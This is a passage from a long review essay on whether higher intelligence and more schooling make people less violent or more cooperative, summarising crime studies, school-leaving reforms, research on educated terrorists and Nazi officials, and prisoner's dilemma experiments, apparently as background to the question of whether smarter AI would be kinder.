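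Studies that ask people about their own crimes also find that offenders tend to have lower IQs. *IQ and delinquency* (Moffitt and Silva, 1988) compared three groups of 13-year-olds in New Zealand: delinquents known to the police, delinquents with no police record, and children who were not delinquent. The two delinquent groups had similar IQs, and both scored lower than the third group. This is good evidence against the idea that the police catch only the less intelligent delinquents, though 13-year-olds have had little time to commit serious crimes. *Intelligence and Crime* reports a correlation of −0.16 between IQ and self-reported serious crime, such as robbery and gang fights, among 257 high-school students in San Diego, which is not much weaker than the typical −0.2. For minor offences, the correlation was −0.08.

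Still, detection probably explains some of the gap in convictions. Frisell and colleagues think that less intelligent offenders may be easier to identify and may do worse under interrogation and in court. Another reader of Thompson's post, who claimed a high IQ and high social standing, reported having no convictions despite being caught by the police committing crimes several times. This reader said they had talked their way out of most of these encounters and an expensive lawyer had dealt with two others.

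Galloway and Pudney point out that if clever people are harder to catch, they also have more reason to commit crime. Skill at avoiding arrest should therefore narrow the true gap in offending between clever and less clever people, even while making it look wider in police records.

### Very intelligent offenders

Few criminologists have studied offenders with very high IQs. *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) compared 465 people with very high IQs to a control group of 756 on eight kinds of violent act, including robbery, serious assault, homicide, bomb-making and attempted suicide. The high-IQ group were more likely to report having done these things, and reported doing them more often. They also reported more arrests but fewer convictions.

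The sample was very unusual, which may explain why the result seems to contradict the Nordic studies. Oleson (2016), in *Criminal Genius*, explains that the high-IQ group came from an exclusive high-IQ society, elite universities and prisons in Britain and the United States. Including prisoners raised the proportion of offenders in the group. Some differences remained when the researchers left the prisoners out, but people who choose to answer a postal questionnaire about their crimes may not be typical of clever people.

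The IQ scores were also rough, because Oleson estimated some of them from people's education, occupation or membership of the society. The control group had an average IQ of 115, so the study compares very clever people with fairly clever ones and provides little evidence about people who score below average. It can't overturn findings from hundreds of thousands of conscripts, but those findings don't rule out Oleson's result either, because the conscripts' tests don't distinguish an IQ of 130 from his group's average of 149.

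In Oleson's figures, the share of people who had ever committed a white-collar crime rose by about three percentage points for every ten IQ points. The offences included copying copyrighted material, forging a signature, misreporting taxes and illegally manipulating financial accounts. A person needs an income to cheat on tax and access to accounts to manipulate them, and clever people are more likely to have both.

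Crimes that require technical skill don't necessarily attract the cleverest people, though. *High tech crime, high intellectual crime?* compared the primary-school test scores of 143 Dutch cybercriminals with those of 143 other offenders and 143 people with no criminal record. The cybercriminals scored higher than the other offenders but lower than the people without a record. But the police had caught all of these cybercriminals, and more skilled ones may have avoided arrest.

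### Harmful motives, impulses or opportunities

Intelligent people might commit less violence because they have fewer harmful motives, because they act less on impulse, or because they have less to gain from crime. Only the first of these would make them more benevolent.

Psychologists have measured some harmful motives directly by studying the "dark triad" of psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and narcissism. If intelligence made people kinder, intelligent people should score lower on these traits. *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* summarises the research. A meta-analysis by O'Boyle and colleagues, which pooled the results of earlier studies, found no relation between intelligence and the dark triad. A later one by Stanek and Ones found a link between Machiavellianism and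 fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Another study reported that more Machiavellian people tend to have higher fluid intelligence. Other studies have found that more psychopathic people tend to be less intelligent, but since psychopathy includes impulsiveness, that doesn't show that intelligent people are less callous.

These results are not conclusive, because manipulative people may lie on questionnaires, and the clever ones may be good at it. But the results don't support the idea that a weaker desire to exploit others explains why high scorers commit much less violence.

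Being clever is also different from understanding how other people feel. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that psychopathic people were somewhat worse at understanding others' feelings (a correlation of −0.23) and Machiavellian people very slightly worse (−0.09). So manipulative people may be good at solving puzzles without being especially good at reading feelings.

Intelligence may even be dangerous in people who already lack concern for others. Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies suggesting that more intelligent psychopaths may be more violent, but they don't expect this to affect the general pattern much.

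There is better evidence that intelligent people act less on impulse. Wertz and colleagues found that childhood self-control predicted a criminal record even after they adjusted for ability, but that ability barely predicted one after they adjusted for self-control and school problems. Many assaults also bring the attacker no benefit, so a man who stops to think will often walk away from a fight even if he doesn't care about the man he would have hit.

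Galloway and Pudney show how opportunity could produce the rest of the gap. They imagine a teenager deciding whether to steal, which brings in money now but takes time from studying and could lead to a criminal record that lowers their wages later. Able teenagers usually gain more from studying, so they have more to lose and will generally steal less than others, even if everyone is equally selfish and equally good at planning. The model suits theft better than violence, but a conviction for assault can also ruin someone's career.

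Stewart-Williams gives much the same explanations for why intelligent people commit less crime: more self-control, more attention to long-term consequences and better opportunities. All three would reduce crime even in a person who cared only about himself. The evidence therefore suggests that impulsive violence and the need to offend are mostly what decline as intelligence rises, and it gives little reason to think that harmful motives decline too. On this account, an intelligent person who could gain by hurting someone and had nothing to lose might be no less dangerous than anyone else.

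## Does schooling make people less violent?

Extra schooling makes people less likely to commit crimes, at least if they would otherwise have left school as early as the law allowed. The evidence is better than it is for intelligence, because governments can change how long children stay at school. The effect is clearer for theft than for violence. Educated people have often organised mass murder and led terrorist groups.

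### Why changes in the law are good evidence

In 2001, 2.57% of British men aged 21 to 25 with no educational qualifications were in prison, compared with 0.3% of those who had some. *The Effect of Education on Criminal Convictions and Incarceration* (Hjalmarsson, Holmlund and Lindquist, 2011) quotes these figures but explains why they don't show that schooling keeps people out of prison. An impatient boy may drop out of school and also steal, and he might have stolen just as much if he had stayed. Crime can also cut schooling short. *Crime and Education* (Machin and Sandi, 2024), a research review, cites evidence from Chicago that locking up young offenders lowers their chance of finishing high school by 13 percentage points.

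Changes to the school-leaving age largely avoid both problems. Machin and Sandi imagine two American states where pupils can leave at 16, and one then raises the age to 17. Impatient boys are presumably as common in the year group just after the change as in the one just before it. If the later group commits less crime, the extra schooling is a likely reason. The other state shows how much crime would have changed anyway, for example if it was falling across the country.

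Most pupils would have stayed in school without the law, so researchers divide the change in crime by the change in average schooling. Suppose a new law raises average schooling by a quarter of a year, and the share of men with a conviction falls from 20% to 19.5%. A full year of schooling would then lower the share by 0.5 ÷ 0.25, or two percentage points. This assumes the law affects crime only through education. The result also applies only to people who stayed longer because the law made them, so it can't show what a university degree does.

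### American school-leaving laws

*The Effect of Education on Crime* (Lochner and Moretti 2002, final version 2004) was the first paper to use this method convincingly. It used the American censuses of 1960, 1970 and 1980, which recorded whether each man was in prison or jail. For each man aged 20 to 60, Lochner and Moretti looked up how many years of schooling his birth state had required when he was 14.

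They then checked that the laws had kept pupils at school. Where a state required nine years instead of eight or fewer, the share of white men who dropped out of high school was 3.3 percentage points lower. The laws had little effect on how many people finished college, so they probably didn't just coincide with a growing enthusiasm for education. Schooling also showed no clear upward trend in the 12 years before a law changed, and states did not spend more on police when they changed their laws.

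Each extra year of schooling lowered the chance of being in prison on census day by about 0.1 percentage points for white men and 0.4 for black men. These numbers are small because few men are in prison at any one time. Among men who had not finished high school, about 0.8% of those who were white and 3.6% of those who were black were in prison, so an extra year cut the rate by a little over a tenth. Lochner and Moretti got almost the same result when they ignored the laws and compared men of the same age and state who had more or less schooling. Differences in character between dropouts and graduates therefore seem to matter less than one might expect.

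The census didn't record what the prisoners had done, so Lochner and Moretti used the FBI's arrest figures for 1960 to 1990. Using the school-leaving laws again, they found that a one-year increase in average schooling reduced arrests for all crimes combined by slightly more than 11%.

Lochner and Moretti's figures for separate offences are weaker evidence, because they come from comparing states and age groups with more or less schooling, without using the laws. An extra year of schooling was associated with almost 30% fewer arrests for murder and assault, 20% fewer for car theft and about 6% fewer for burglary and other theft. Arrests for robbery were almost unchanged, and arrests for rape were higher. Lochner and Moretti wondered whether more educated women were more likely to report rape, but found no sign of this in a national survey of victims.

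Police and judges might also treat educated offenders more gently. To check, Lochner and Moretti used a survey that asked young people about their own crimes. White men who had finished high school were 11 percentage points less likely than dropouts to report a violent crime and 13 points less likely to report a property crime. The gaps barely changed when the researchers adjusted for the men's cognitive test scores, parents' education and family income. So the higher graduation rate of cleverer pupils doesn't seem to fully explain why graduates commit less crime.

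### Reforms in Britain and Sweden

England and Wales raised the school leaving age from 15 to 16 in September 1972. Machin, Marie and Vujić (2010), in *The Crime Reducing Effect of Education*, compared the convictions of men born shortly before and after the cut-off. The reform reduced the share of men with no qualifications by 5.7 percentage points and men's conviction rate by about 4.7%. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis with a false reform date of 1969, so the result probably doesn't just reflect a general trend.

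Each drop of one percentage point in the share of men without qualifications cut property convictions by 0.85 to 1%. The estimate for violent crime was too imprecise to distinguish a useful reduction from none. The results for women were also unclear, because so few women had convictions.

Swedish municipalities extended compulsory schooling from seven or eight years to nine at different times between 1949 and 1962. Hjalmarsson and colleagues could therefore compare people of the same age with different schooling requirements who would later look for work in the same economy. Their data covered a quarter of all Swedes born between 1943 and 1955, with court records up to 2007. Each extra year of schooling reduced a man's chance of ever being convicted by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 32%, and his chance of a prison sentence by 16%. Property convictions became 10% less likely and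 violent convictions 13% less likely.

These results depend on how the researchers allow for trends within each municipality. Without any allowance, extra schooling has no statistically significant effect on whether men have a conviction. Allowing for curved trends as well as straight ones makes the estimates too imprecise to be significant. The Swedish reform also stopped schools from sorting pupils by ability early, so some of the effect could come from having different classmates.

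The 2011 study found that schooling reduced women's convictions too, including those for violent crime. But in the final version (2015), which used 70% of the population, the effect on women was no longer statistically significant, according to Machin and Sandi, though the effect on men remained.

The reform may also have affected the next generation. *The Effect of Education Policy on Crime* (Ahrsjö, Meghir and colleagues, 2012, revised 2025) found that sons whose fathers went through the new system were 0.8 percentage points less likely to have a conviction by the age of 29, a drop of about 3%. Violent crime was among the types that fell. The paper found no such effect for the sons of affected mothers. That fits with schooling being the cause, because the reform changed little for girls, most of whom were already staying at school for nine years.

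A later Swedish reform made upper-secondary courses longer and more general. *Education and criminal behavior* (2015) found that it reduced property crime but did not significantly reduce violent crime. The table compares these results with the American evidence on teenagers in Machin and Sandi's review.

| Change in schooling | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, leaving age raised to 16 (men) | fell | no clear effect |
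| Sweden, nine compulsory years (men, per extra year) | 10% lower | 13% lower |
| Sweden, longer upper-secondary courses | fell | no significant fall |
| American states with a leaving age of 18 rather than 16 or 17 (arrests at ages 16 to 18) | 10% lower | 23% lower |
| American school days compared with days off (under-18s) | 14% lower | 28% higher |

Some studies may have failed to find an effect on violence because they had too few violent convictions to analyze, since these are much rarer than convictions for theft. The last row, by contrast, shows violence rising while young people are at school.

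### How schooling reduces crime

School keeps teenagers away from other people's property, but it also brings them together, and some of them fight. Jacob and Lefgren compared school days with days when American schools closed for teacher training, and found that young people committed less property crime but more violent crime on school days. A study of teachers' strikes in Washington State found the same pattern, with property crime by young people up 29% on strike days and violent crime down 32%.

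Some of the 23% fall in violent arrests among American teenagers may have occurred because violence moved from the street to school, where it was less likely to lead to an arrest. Machin and Sandi report that schools recorded 21% more crime in states that raised the leaving age to 18, and that victims are less likely to report crimes that happen at school.

Keeping teenagers in school could also reduce crime later, even if they learn nothing there. *Why does education reduce crime?* (Bell, Costa and Machin, 2022) studied American reforms between 1980 and 2010. Crime fell both while the teenagers were at school and afterwards. But the reforms had at best very modest effects on how much education people completed and what they earned, according to a summary by IZA, a labour research institute. Bell and colleagues think that teenagers who stay out of trouble in the most crime-prone years are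 more likely to stay out of it later. If so, the earlier studies, which divided the fall in crime by the extra schooling, attributed to education an effect that came partly from supervision.

Supervision is less likely to explain why the older Swedish reform reduced convictions. An extra year of schooling cut the chance of a conviction by 4.5% between the ages of 18 and 29, and by 15% between 40 and 49. If the main benefit had been keeping boys busy at 15, one would expect the effect to be largest soon after they left school.

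**Better wages and more patience.** A simplified version of Lochner and Moretti's model shows how both of these could reduce crime. A man will steal if

*R* − *w* > *ρ* × *π* × *P*

where *R* is what he gains from the theft, *w* is what he could earn in the same time, *π* is the chance of punishment, *P* is how bad the punishment would be and *ρ* is the weight he gives to the future. Suppose he can steal goods worth £300 or earn £60, and has a 20% chance of a punishment as bad as losing £1,500. If he gives the future a weight of 0.7, he steals, because the £240 he gains by stealing instead of working is more than 0.7 × 0.2 × £1,500, or £210. If schooling raises his wage to £100, the gain drops to £200 and he goes to work. If it raises his patience to 0.9 instead, the punishment counts for £270 and he also goes to work. In neither case does he care any more than before about the person he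 would have robbed.

There is fairly good evidence that schooling reduces arrests by raising wages. Lochner and Moretti combined the higher pay of high-school graduates with other economists' estimates of how wages affect arrests. They calculated that raising the graduation rate by ten percentage points should reduce arrests by 5 to 10% through wages alone. Their own estimates of the total effect were about 6 to 10%, so wages could explain most or all of it.

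But extra compulsory schooling may raise wages less than economists used to think. *The Returns to Education*, a review of 66 estimates, found an average wage gain of 8.5% per year of schooling and clear signs that researchers had left negative results unpublished. The same bias could affect research on crime.

Higher wages could reduce violence as well as theft. Lochner and Moretti suggest that a well-paid man loses more income during a long prison sentence, which is more common for violent crimes. This could explain why some studies find that violence falls as much as theft.

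None of these studies of school-leaving laws measured patience directly. But an American study by the economist James Heckman and colleagues, which Machin and Sandi describe, fits the British and New Zealand evidence that self-control matters more than ability. Among men with the lowest cognitive and non-cognitive skills, moving to the top of the range in non-cognitive skills, such as self-discipline, would reduce the chance of going to prison far more than moving to the top in cognitive skills, which would reduce it only slightly.

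**Changed values.** Schools might also teach children to care about other people, which would be the mechanism most relevant to whether smarter AI will be kinder. Court records can't show this, because they don't record why someone stayed out of trouble. White-collar crime offers a partial test, because education gives people more opportunities to commit it. Cano-Urbina and Lochner's *The Effect of Education and School Quality on Female Crime* found that schooling reduced American women's arrests for violence and theft but not for white-collar crime. Schooling may have made these women more honest while the extra opportunities cancelled out the effect, but the result doesn't support the idea that it changed their values.

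*Education as Liberation?* (Friedman et al., 2016) studied a Kenyan programme that offered scholarships to girls in randomly chosen schools. The programme raised test scores and secondary schooling. Several years later, the young women from those schools were less willing to accept domestic violence than those from other schools, but more likely to think that political violence could be legitimate. Education seems to have made them less deferential to the authority of both husbands and governments.

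### Schooling and civil war

Countries with more schooling have fewer civil wars. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler (2004) studied wars that began between 1960 and 1999 in *Greed and Grievance in Civil War*. They estimated that an average country had about an 11.5% risk of a civil war starting in any five-year period, and that the risk would be about 8.6% if the share of boys in secondary school were ten percentage points higher. They explain this much as Lochner and Moretti explain theft, by arguing that a young man with good prospects gives up more by joining a rebel army.

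Comparisons between countries can't establish that schooling makes people less violent, because richer countries can afford both more schools and stronger armies. Fighting also closes schools, and old conflicts often start again, so earlier wars could explain both low schooling and later violence. Inferring from national figures that educated people are less willing to fight risks the ecological fallacy, since a government that builds schools may instead win the loyalty of the pupils' parents.

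Indonesia's government built more than 61,000 primary schools in the 1970s, and some districts received many more than others. In *Education and Conflict*, Dominic Rohner and Alessandro Saia compared political violence in 289 districts between 1955 and 1994, and found that it fell where the government built more schools. People in those districts also became more trusting and more tolerant of other religions, and peaceful protest partly replaced violence. This is some of the best evidence that schooling can change attitudes for the better. It is hard to reconcile with the Kenyan result, unless the effect depends on what schools teach and whether people have a peaceful way to complain.

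### Educated terrorists

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many politicians blamed terrorism on poverty and ignorance. In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková (2003) tested this by comparing 129 dead fighters of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, with Lebanese people of similar age. About 47% of the fighters had at least a secondary education, compared with 38% of the population, and the fighters were slightly less likely to come from poor families. In opinion polls of Palestinians, more educated people were no less likely than others to support attacks on Israelis.

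This doesn't show that education makes people want to become terrorists, because armed groups choose among their volunteers. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita made this point in *The Quality of Terror* (2005). For example, a country might have a million men who left school early, 400 of whom volunteer for a terrorist group, and 200,000 graduates, 40 of whom volunteer. The graduates are half as likely to volunteer. But if the group has room for only 50 people and prefers graduates, it will take all 40, and 80% of its members will be graduates.

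Armed groups have good reason to prefer educated recruits. In *Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (2007), Efraim Benmelech and Claude Berrebi studied Palestinian attackers between 2000 and 2005. Organisations tended to send older and more educated bombers to more important targets. These bombers were less likely to fail or be caught, and killed and injured more people.

The subject that terrorists studied also matters. In *Why Are There So Many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog (2009) collected the biographies of 404 members of violent Islamist groups. Of the 178 whose university subject they could find, 78 (44%) were engineers, a far higher share than among students in their home countries. Gambetta and Hertog doubt that this is mainly because the groups wanted people who could build bombs. They think that many engineers were angry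 because their countries had no suitable jobs for them, and that engineering attracts some people with a strong desire for order and certainty. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find good jobs, they were not unusually common among extremists.

If Gambetta and Hertog are right about jobs, education can increase the risk of violence when it raises hopes for jobs that the economy doesn't provide. The wage effect in the crime studies works in the opposite direction, where education reduces crime because people who earn more have more to lose.

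### Doctorates and mass murder

In January 1942, fifteen senior Nazi officials met in Wannsee, near Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Eight of them had doctorates. In *An Uncompromising Generation*, the historian Michael Wildt studied 221 leading members of the Reich Security Main Office, which ran much of the killing. About two-thirds had been to university and about a third had a doctorate, at a time when very few Germans did.

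Many of the men who did the shooting had much less education. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* describes Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 men who shot at least 38,000 Jews in Poland. Most were working-class, came from Hamburg and had left school at about 14 or 15. So the doctorates don't show that educated Germans were more willing to kill. The German state usually recruited senior officials from university graduates, especially lawyers, and it continued to do so when choosing officials to carry out the genocide.

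These cases show that education doesn't always prevent people from becoming murderers, but it could still make violence less common on average. Many thousands of Germans with doctorates organised no killings, and most people who leave school early never assault anyone. The studies of school-leaving laws can't show whether higher education made people like the officials at Wannsee more or less dangerous, because those laws affected only pupils who wanted to leave early.

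But averages over people can hide how many deaths each participant in organised violence causes. Educated officials drafted the decrees, compiled the lists and arranged the trains that allowed Germany to murder millions of people. Suppose education halves the chance that someone takes part in political violence, from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, but triples the number of people a participant can kill. The expected number of deaths would then rise by half, even though fewer people would be violent.

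## Are more intelligent people more cooperative?

More intelligent people cooperate more in some laboratory games, mainly when they play with the same partner repeatedly. In games played only once, where cooperating can't benefit them later, the results are mixed and the differences are small. This pattern suggests that intelligence does more to help people see when cooperating will benefit them than to make them care about the other player.

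Experimenters can test this, because they can change what a player stands to gain and watch whether the player's conduct changes too.

### When a selfish player should cooperate

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player, but only if future rounds matter enough to that player.

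Imagine a partner who cooperates until you defect and then defects for ever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. Let δ be the weight you give to the next round compared with this one. It combines your patience with the chance that there will be a next round, so if the game has a 75% chance of continuing and you don't mind waiting, δ is 0.75. The choice works out like this:

1. If you always cooperate, you get 3 points in every round, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).
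2. If you defect now, you get 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
3. Cooperating is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ.
4. So δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Defecting gains you 2 points now and loses you 2 points in every later round. When δ is 0.5, all the later rounds together count as much as the present one, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

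This calculation doesn't require you to care about your partner. If you cared enough, you would cooperate even in a single round. Against a cooperator, valuing each of your partner's points at two-thirds of one of your own is enough, because mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + ⅔ × 3 = 5, the same as defecting. Kind and far-sighted players are therefore hard to tell apart in a repeated game, but you can distinguish them in a single round if they understand it.

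The economist Garett Jones expects people with higher IQs to do well in repeated games. In an article for Evonomics, he argues that they tend to be more patient and more perceptive about what game they are playing and what they would gain by cooperating. If he is right, intelligence could make people cooperate more through these traits, without making them any less selfish.

### Comparing universities, then pairs of students

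Jones (2008) collected 36 prisoner's dilemma experiments run at universities between 1959 and 2003. He compared each school's average score on the SAT, an American college admission test, with how often its students cooperated. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their school's average score, according to the abstract quoted in the forum post *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*.

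Jones compared schools rather than people, so concluding that more intelligent individuals cooperate more risks the ecological fallacy. Students at a selective college may come from richer families and care less about winning a few dollars. They may also live on a small campus, where they expect to see their partner again. Either difference could raise cooperation at the school even if intelligence had no effect.

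In *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel avoided this problem by testing students at a single university. Each student played ten rounds with the same anonymous partner. In each round, the two students earned $1 each if both cooperated and 25 cents each if both defected. If only one defected, that student earned $1.50. Afterwards the students took a Raven's intelligence test.

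A student's own test score barely predicted how often that student cooperated. But when both members of a pair scored one standard deviation above average, they cooperated with each other in about 32% of rounds, compared with 22% for the average pair. This makes some sense, because even a high-scoring player can't sustain cooperation alone.

The difference seems to have begun in the second round. Opening moves were unrelated to intelligence, but among the 51 students whose pair had opened with mutual cooperation, higher scorers were more likely to cooperate again. That is a small sample, and the whole study had only 83 pairs. The estimate for individuals was also too imprecise to rule out an effect of several percentage points, so the study doesn't show that a person's own intelligence makes no difference.

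Other studies of individuals have had mixed results. In one described by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, identical and fraternal twins played 100 rounds against their own twin. Pairs with higher average IQs cooperated more (a correlation of 0.31), but twins have a relationship to protect outside the laboratory. An older study with 150 rounds found a correlation of only 0.1 for pairs, too weak to distinguish from chance, and a ten-round study found no significant relation between a person's cognitive ability and how often they cooperated.

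Better reasoning doesn't always favour cooperation, even in a repeated game. The students in the 2014 experiment knew that the tenth round would be the last. A selfish player should defect in that round, because nothing follows it. Both players can foresee this, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Two selfish players who followed this argument, and knew this about each other, would never cooperate. Most students didn't go that far, but their cooperation rate fell from 52% in the first round to 23% in the last.

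### Groups sorted by intelligence

The most detailed evidence comes from a University of Warwick paper, *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016), which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2019. The researchers gave students a Raven's test. Two days later, those who had scored above the median played in one session and the rest in another. Almost nobody guessed how the groups had been chosen.

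Each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. After every round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing with the same partner. When it ended, each student began a new game with somebody else, and this went on for 45 minutes.

In the first few games, the high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often. The high-scoring groups then learned to cooperate 80 to 90% of the time, while the low-scoring groups stayed at about 40%. High scorers also decided faster and so played more games, but they still cooperated more than low scorers after the same amount of play.

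If intelligence had made the students kinder, the high scorers should have cooperated more from the start. When Proto and colleagues sorted other students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism, the more agreeable groups did cooperate more in the first round, by about ten percentage points. That gap shrank with experience, whereas the gap between intelligence groups grew. High and low scorers also gave similar answers when asked whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice.

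The researchers then made the future matter less by cutting the chance of another round from 75% to 50%. Cooperation can still be worthwhile in both versions, because the formula above only requires δ to be at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08. But the formula assumes that your partner starts by cooperating. If you don't know whether they will, opening with cooperation is a gamble, and a worse one when the game is short. The table compares a player who always defects with one who cooperates first and stops if the partner defects.

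| | 75% chance of another round | 50% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a game | 4 rounds | 2 rounds |
| Points gained by cooperating if the partner uses the same strategy | 67 | 21 |
| Points lost by cooperating if the partner always defects | 13 | 13 |
| Share of cooperative partners needed to break even | 16% | 38% |

In the shorter game, the gap between high and low scorers mostly disappeared. Both groups rarely cooperated, except in one session of high scorers where cooperation increased. The high scorers therefore had no general inclination to cooperate, and Proto and colleagues conclude that intelligence "modulates the response to incentives". High scorers in the shorter game would have earned more if they had all cooperated, but they usually didn't, so intelligence didn't always lead to the best result for the group.

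The low scorers weren't simply more selfish either. Late in the longer game, a student in a low-scoring group could earn about 28% more by cooperating conditionally than by always defecting, yet an estimated 44% of the students in these groups always defected. A selfish person who understood the game would have changed strategy. In the shorter game, always defecting was the best choice for low scorers, and about three-quarters of them did so.

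### How small mistakes end cooperation

Low scorers were also more likely to defect immediately after a round in which both players had cooperated. None of the strategies the researchers identified involves this, so they count it as an error. They compare it to goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. In an earlier experiment on goal neglect, people read out letters from one side of a screen and had to switch sides when a minus sign appeared. People with lower scores were more likely to fail to switch.

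Even rare errors can end cooperation, because both players must avoid them in every round. If each player had a hypothetical 2% chance of defecting by mistake in any round, a pair would have an 89% chance of playing three rounds without a mistake. With an 8% error rate, that would fall to 61%. A partner who has just lost 36 points may not believe it was a mistake, and may defect in return.

Intelligence made little difference in games without a temptation to defect. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2018), in *Why societies cooperate*, describe the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but one who tries it alone gets little, and either can catch a hare without help. Once both are hunting the stag, neither gains by switching, even in the short term. Both intelligence groups quickly learned to hunt the stag together and kept doing so. Intelligence therefore seems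 to help when people must give up something now to protect something larger later.

In the same article, the researchers call intelligence the primary condition for a cohesive, cooperative society. That claim goes well beyond their evidence. A student who betrayed a cooperative partner got 50 points instead of 48, so even someone who planned only a little way ahead had little reason to defect. A company treasurer who could steal enough to retire on has much more to gain, and intelligence might help them see that. The researchers also sorted students by intelligence but couldn't assign it at random, so some related trait could explain part of the difference.

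The main result did replicate in another country. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) ran the longer game with 214 people in Heidelberg. High-scoring and low-scoring groups again started at about the same level, and the high-scoring groups came to cooperate more. But this time the low-scoring groups also learned to cooperate, though more slowly and less completely, so such groups are not always limited to the 40% seen at Warwick.

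Half of the people in Heidelberg played in groups that mixed higher and lower scorers. Over roughly the first half of a session, low-scoring groups cooperated about 22 percentage points less than mixed groups, and high-scoring groups about 10 points more. Lower scorers earned more and learned to cooperate faster when they played with higher scorers. The higher scorers earned less than they would have among themselves, though this disadvantage faded in the second half.

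The higher scorers helped their partners learn, but in mixed groups they were less likely to return to cooperation after a partner defected than they were among other high scorers. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players sometimes forget where they are in their strategy or press the wrong button. The more often partners make such errors, the less a player gains by forgiving them. A player can tolerate one defection from a reliable partner, but may do better to stop cooperating with an unreliable one.

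In both experiments, players didn't know how their partner had scored. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that people cooperate less when they know their partner's score. More intelligent players were less trusting of partners of lower ability. In another game, where two players must agree on an outcome but prefer different ones, more intelligent players tried to force their own favourite when the difference in payoffs was small. Their understanding of the game made them better partners for other intelligent players, but not reliably for everyone else.

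### Games played only once

The largest of these studies of one-off games, *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2009), tested 1,066 trainee truck drivers at an American company rather than students. The trainees played a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Both players start with $5. The first sends all of it or nothing, and the second then decides how much of their own $5 to send back. The researchers double whatever either player sends. Partners were anonymous, and each trainee said what they would do in both roles.

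Trainees with higher IQs were slightly more likely to send the $5 (a correlation of 0.07). Sending it might reflect trust or generosity, but it was also a good investment, because people who sent $5 got back $7.46 on average. Most trainees underestimated how trustworthy the others were, and the more intelligent ones guessed more accurately. When Burks and colleagues adjusted for willingness to take risks and for how much trainees expected to get back, the relation between IQ and sending shrank by about a quarter and was only borderline statistically significant.

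The second player's choice is more informative about motives, because the game then ends and a purely selfish player would keep all the money. More intelligent trainees returned slightly more to a partner who had sent them $5 (a correlation of 0.09). This is some of the best evidence that the link between intelligence and cooperation isn't only due to self-interested calculation.

When the partner had sent nothing, more intelligent trainees gave less, and this relation was stronger (a correlation of −0.17). Giving would still have been efficient, because the partner would have received two dollars for each dollar given. The more intelligent trainees thus distinguished more sharply between partners who had treated them well and partners who hadn't. That may be fair, but it doesn't show greater concern for everyone's welfare. Both relations are weak. IQ shares less than 1% of its variation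 with generosity towards a kind partner and about 3% with generosity towards an unkind one.

In an ordinary one-shot game, the players choose at the same time and know nothing about each other. *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Kanazawa and Fontaine, 2013) tested 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Of those with above-median intelligence, 37% cooperated, compared with 53% of the others.

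Kanazawa and Fontaine suggest that our ancestors rarely had anonymous encounters with strangers they would never meet again. People may therefore behave as if somebody will find out, unless they are intelligent enough to grasp that nobody can. To test this, the researchers showed half of the participants a video of a man looking at the camera while playing the same game, and the other half a blank screen. Of those who saw the video, 56% cooperated, compared with 35% of those who saw the blank screen. The video seemed to affect mainly the less intelligent half, but the sample was too small to establish that.

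The finding that intelligent people defect more is fragile. If about five more people in the more intelligent half had cooperated, the two halves would have cooperated equally often. Nearly everyone in the sample was also well above average in intelligence, so the comparison leaves out most of the population. The less intelligent half cooperated 53% of the time, which is about what one would expect from people who didn't understand the payoffs and picked at random, so they may have been more confused rather than kinder.

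*In Search of Homo economicus* (Yamagishi et al., 2014) studied 446 residents of fairly wealthy Tokyo suburbs. Thirty-one of them always kept all the money for themselves in several rounds of economic games. These people had high IQs and tended to think carefully before they decided. According to PsyPost, they scored higher on intelligence than the other groups and were less impulsive than even those who consistently cooperated.

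This shows that high intelligence and good self-control can go together with complete indifference to a partner's payoff. It doesn't show that most intelligent people are selfish, because even if all 31 had belonged to the most intelligent quarter of the sample, they would have made up only about 28% of that quarter. The crime studies found that self-control protects against violence, but here some of the most self-controlled people were also the least generous.

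### Giving to someone who can't give back

The simplest test of generosity is the dictator game. One person receives some money and decides how much to give to somebody else. The recipient can't reward or punish the giver, so the game comes closer to measuring benevolence than the prisoner's dilemma does.

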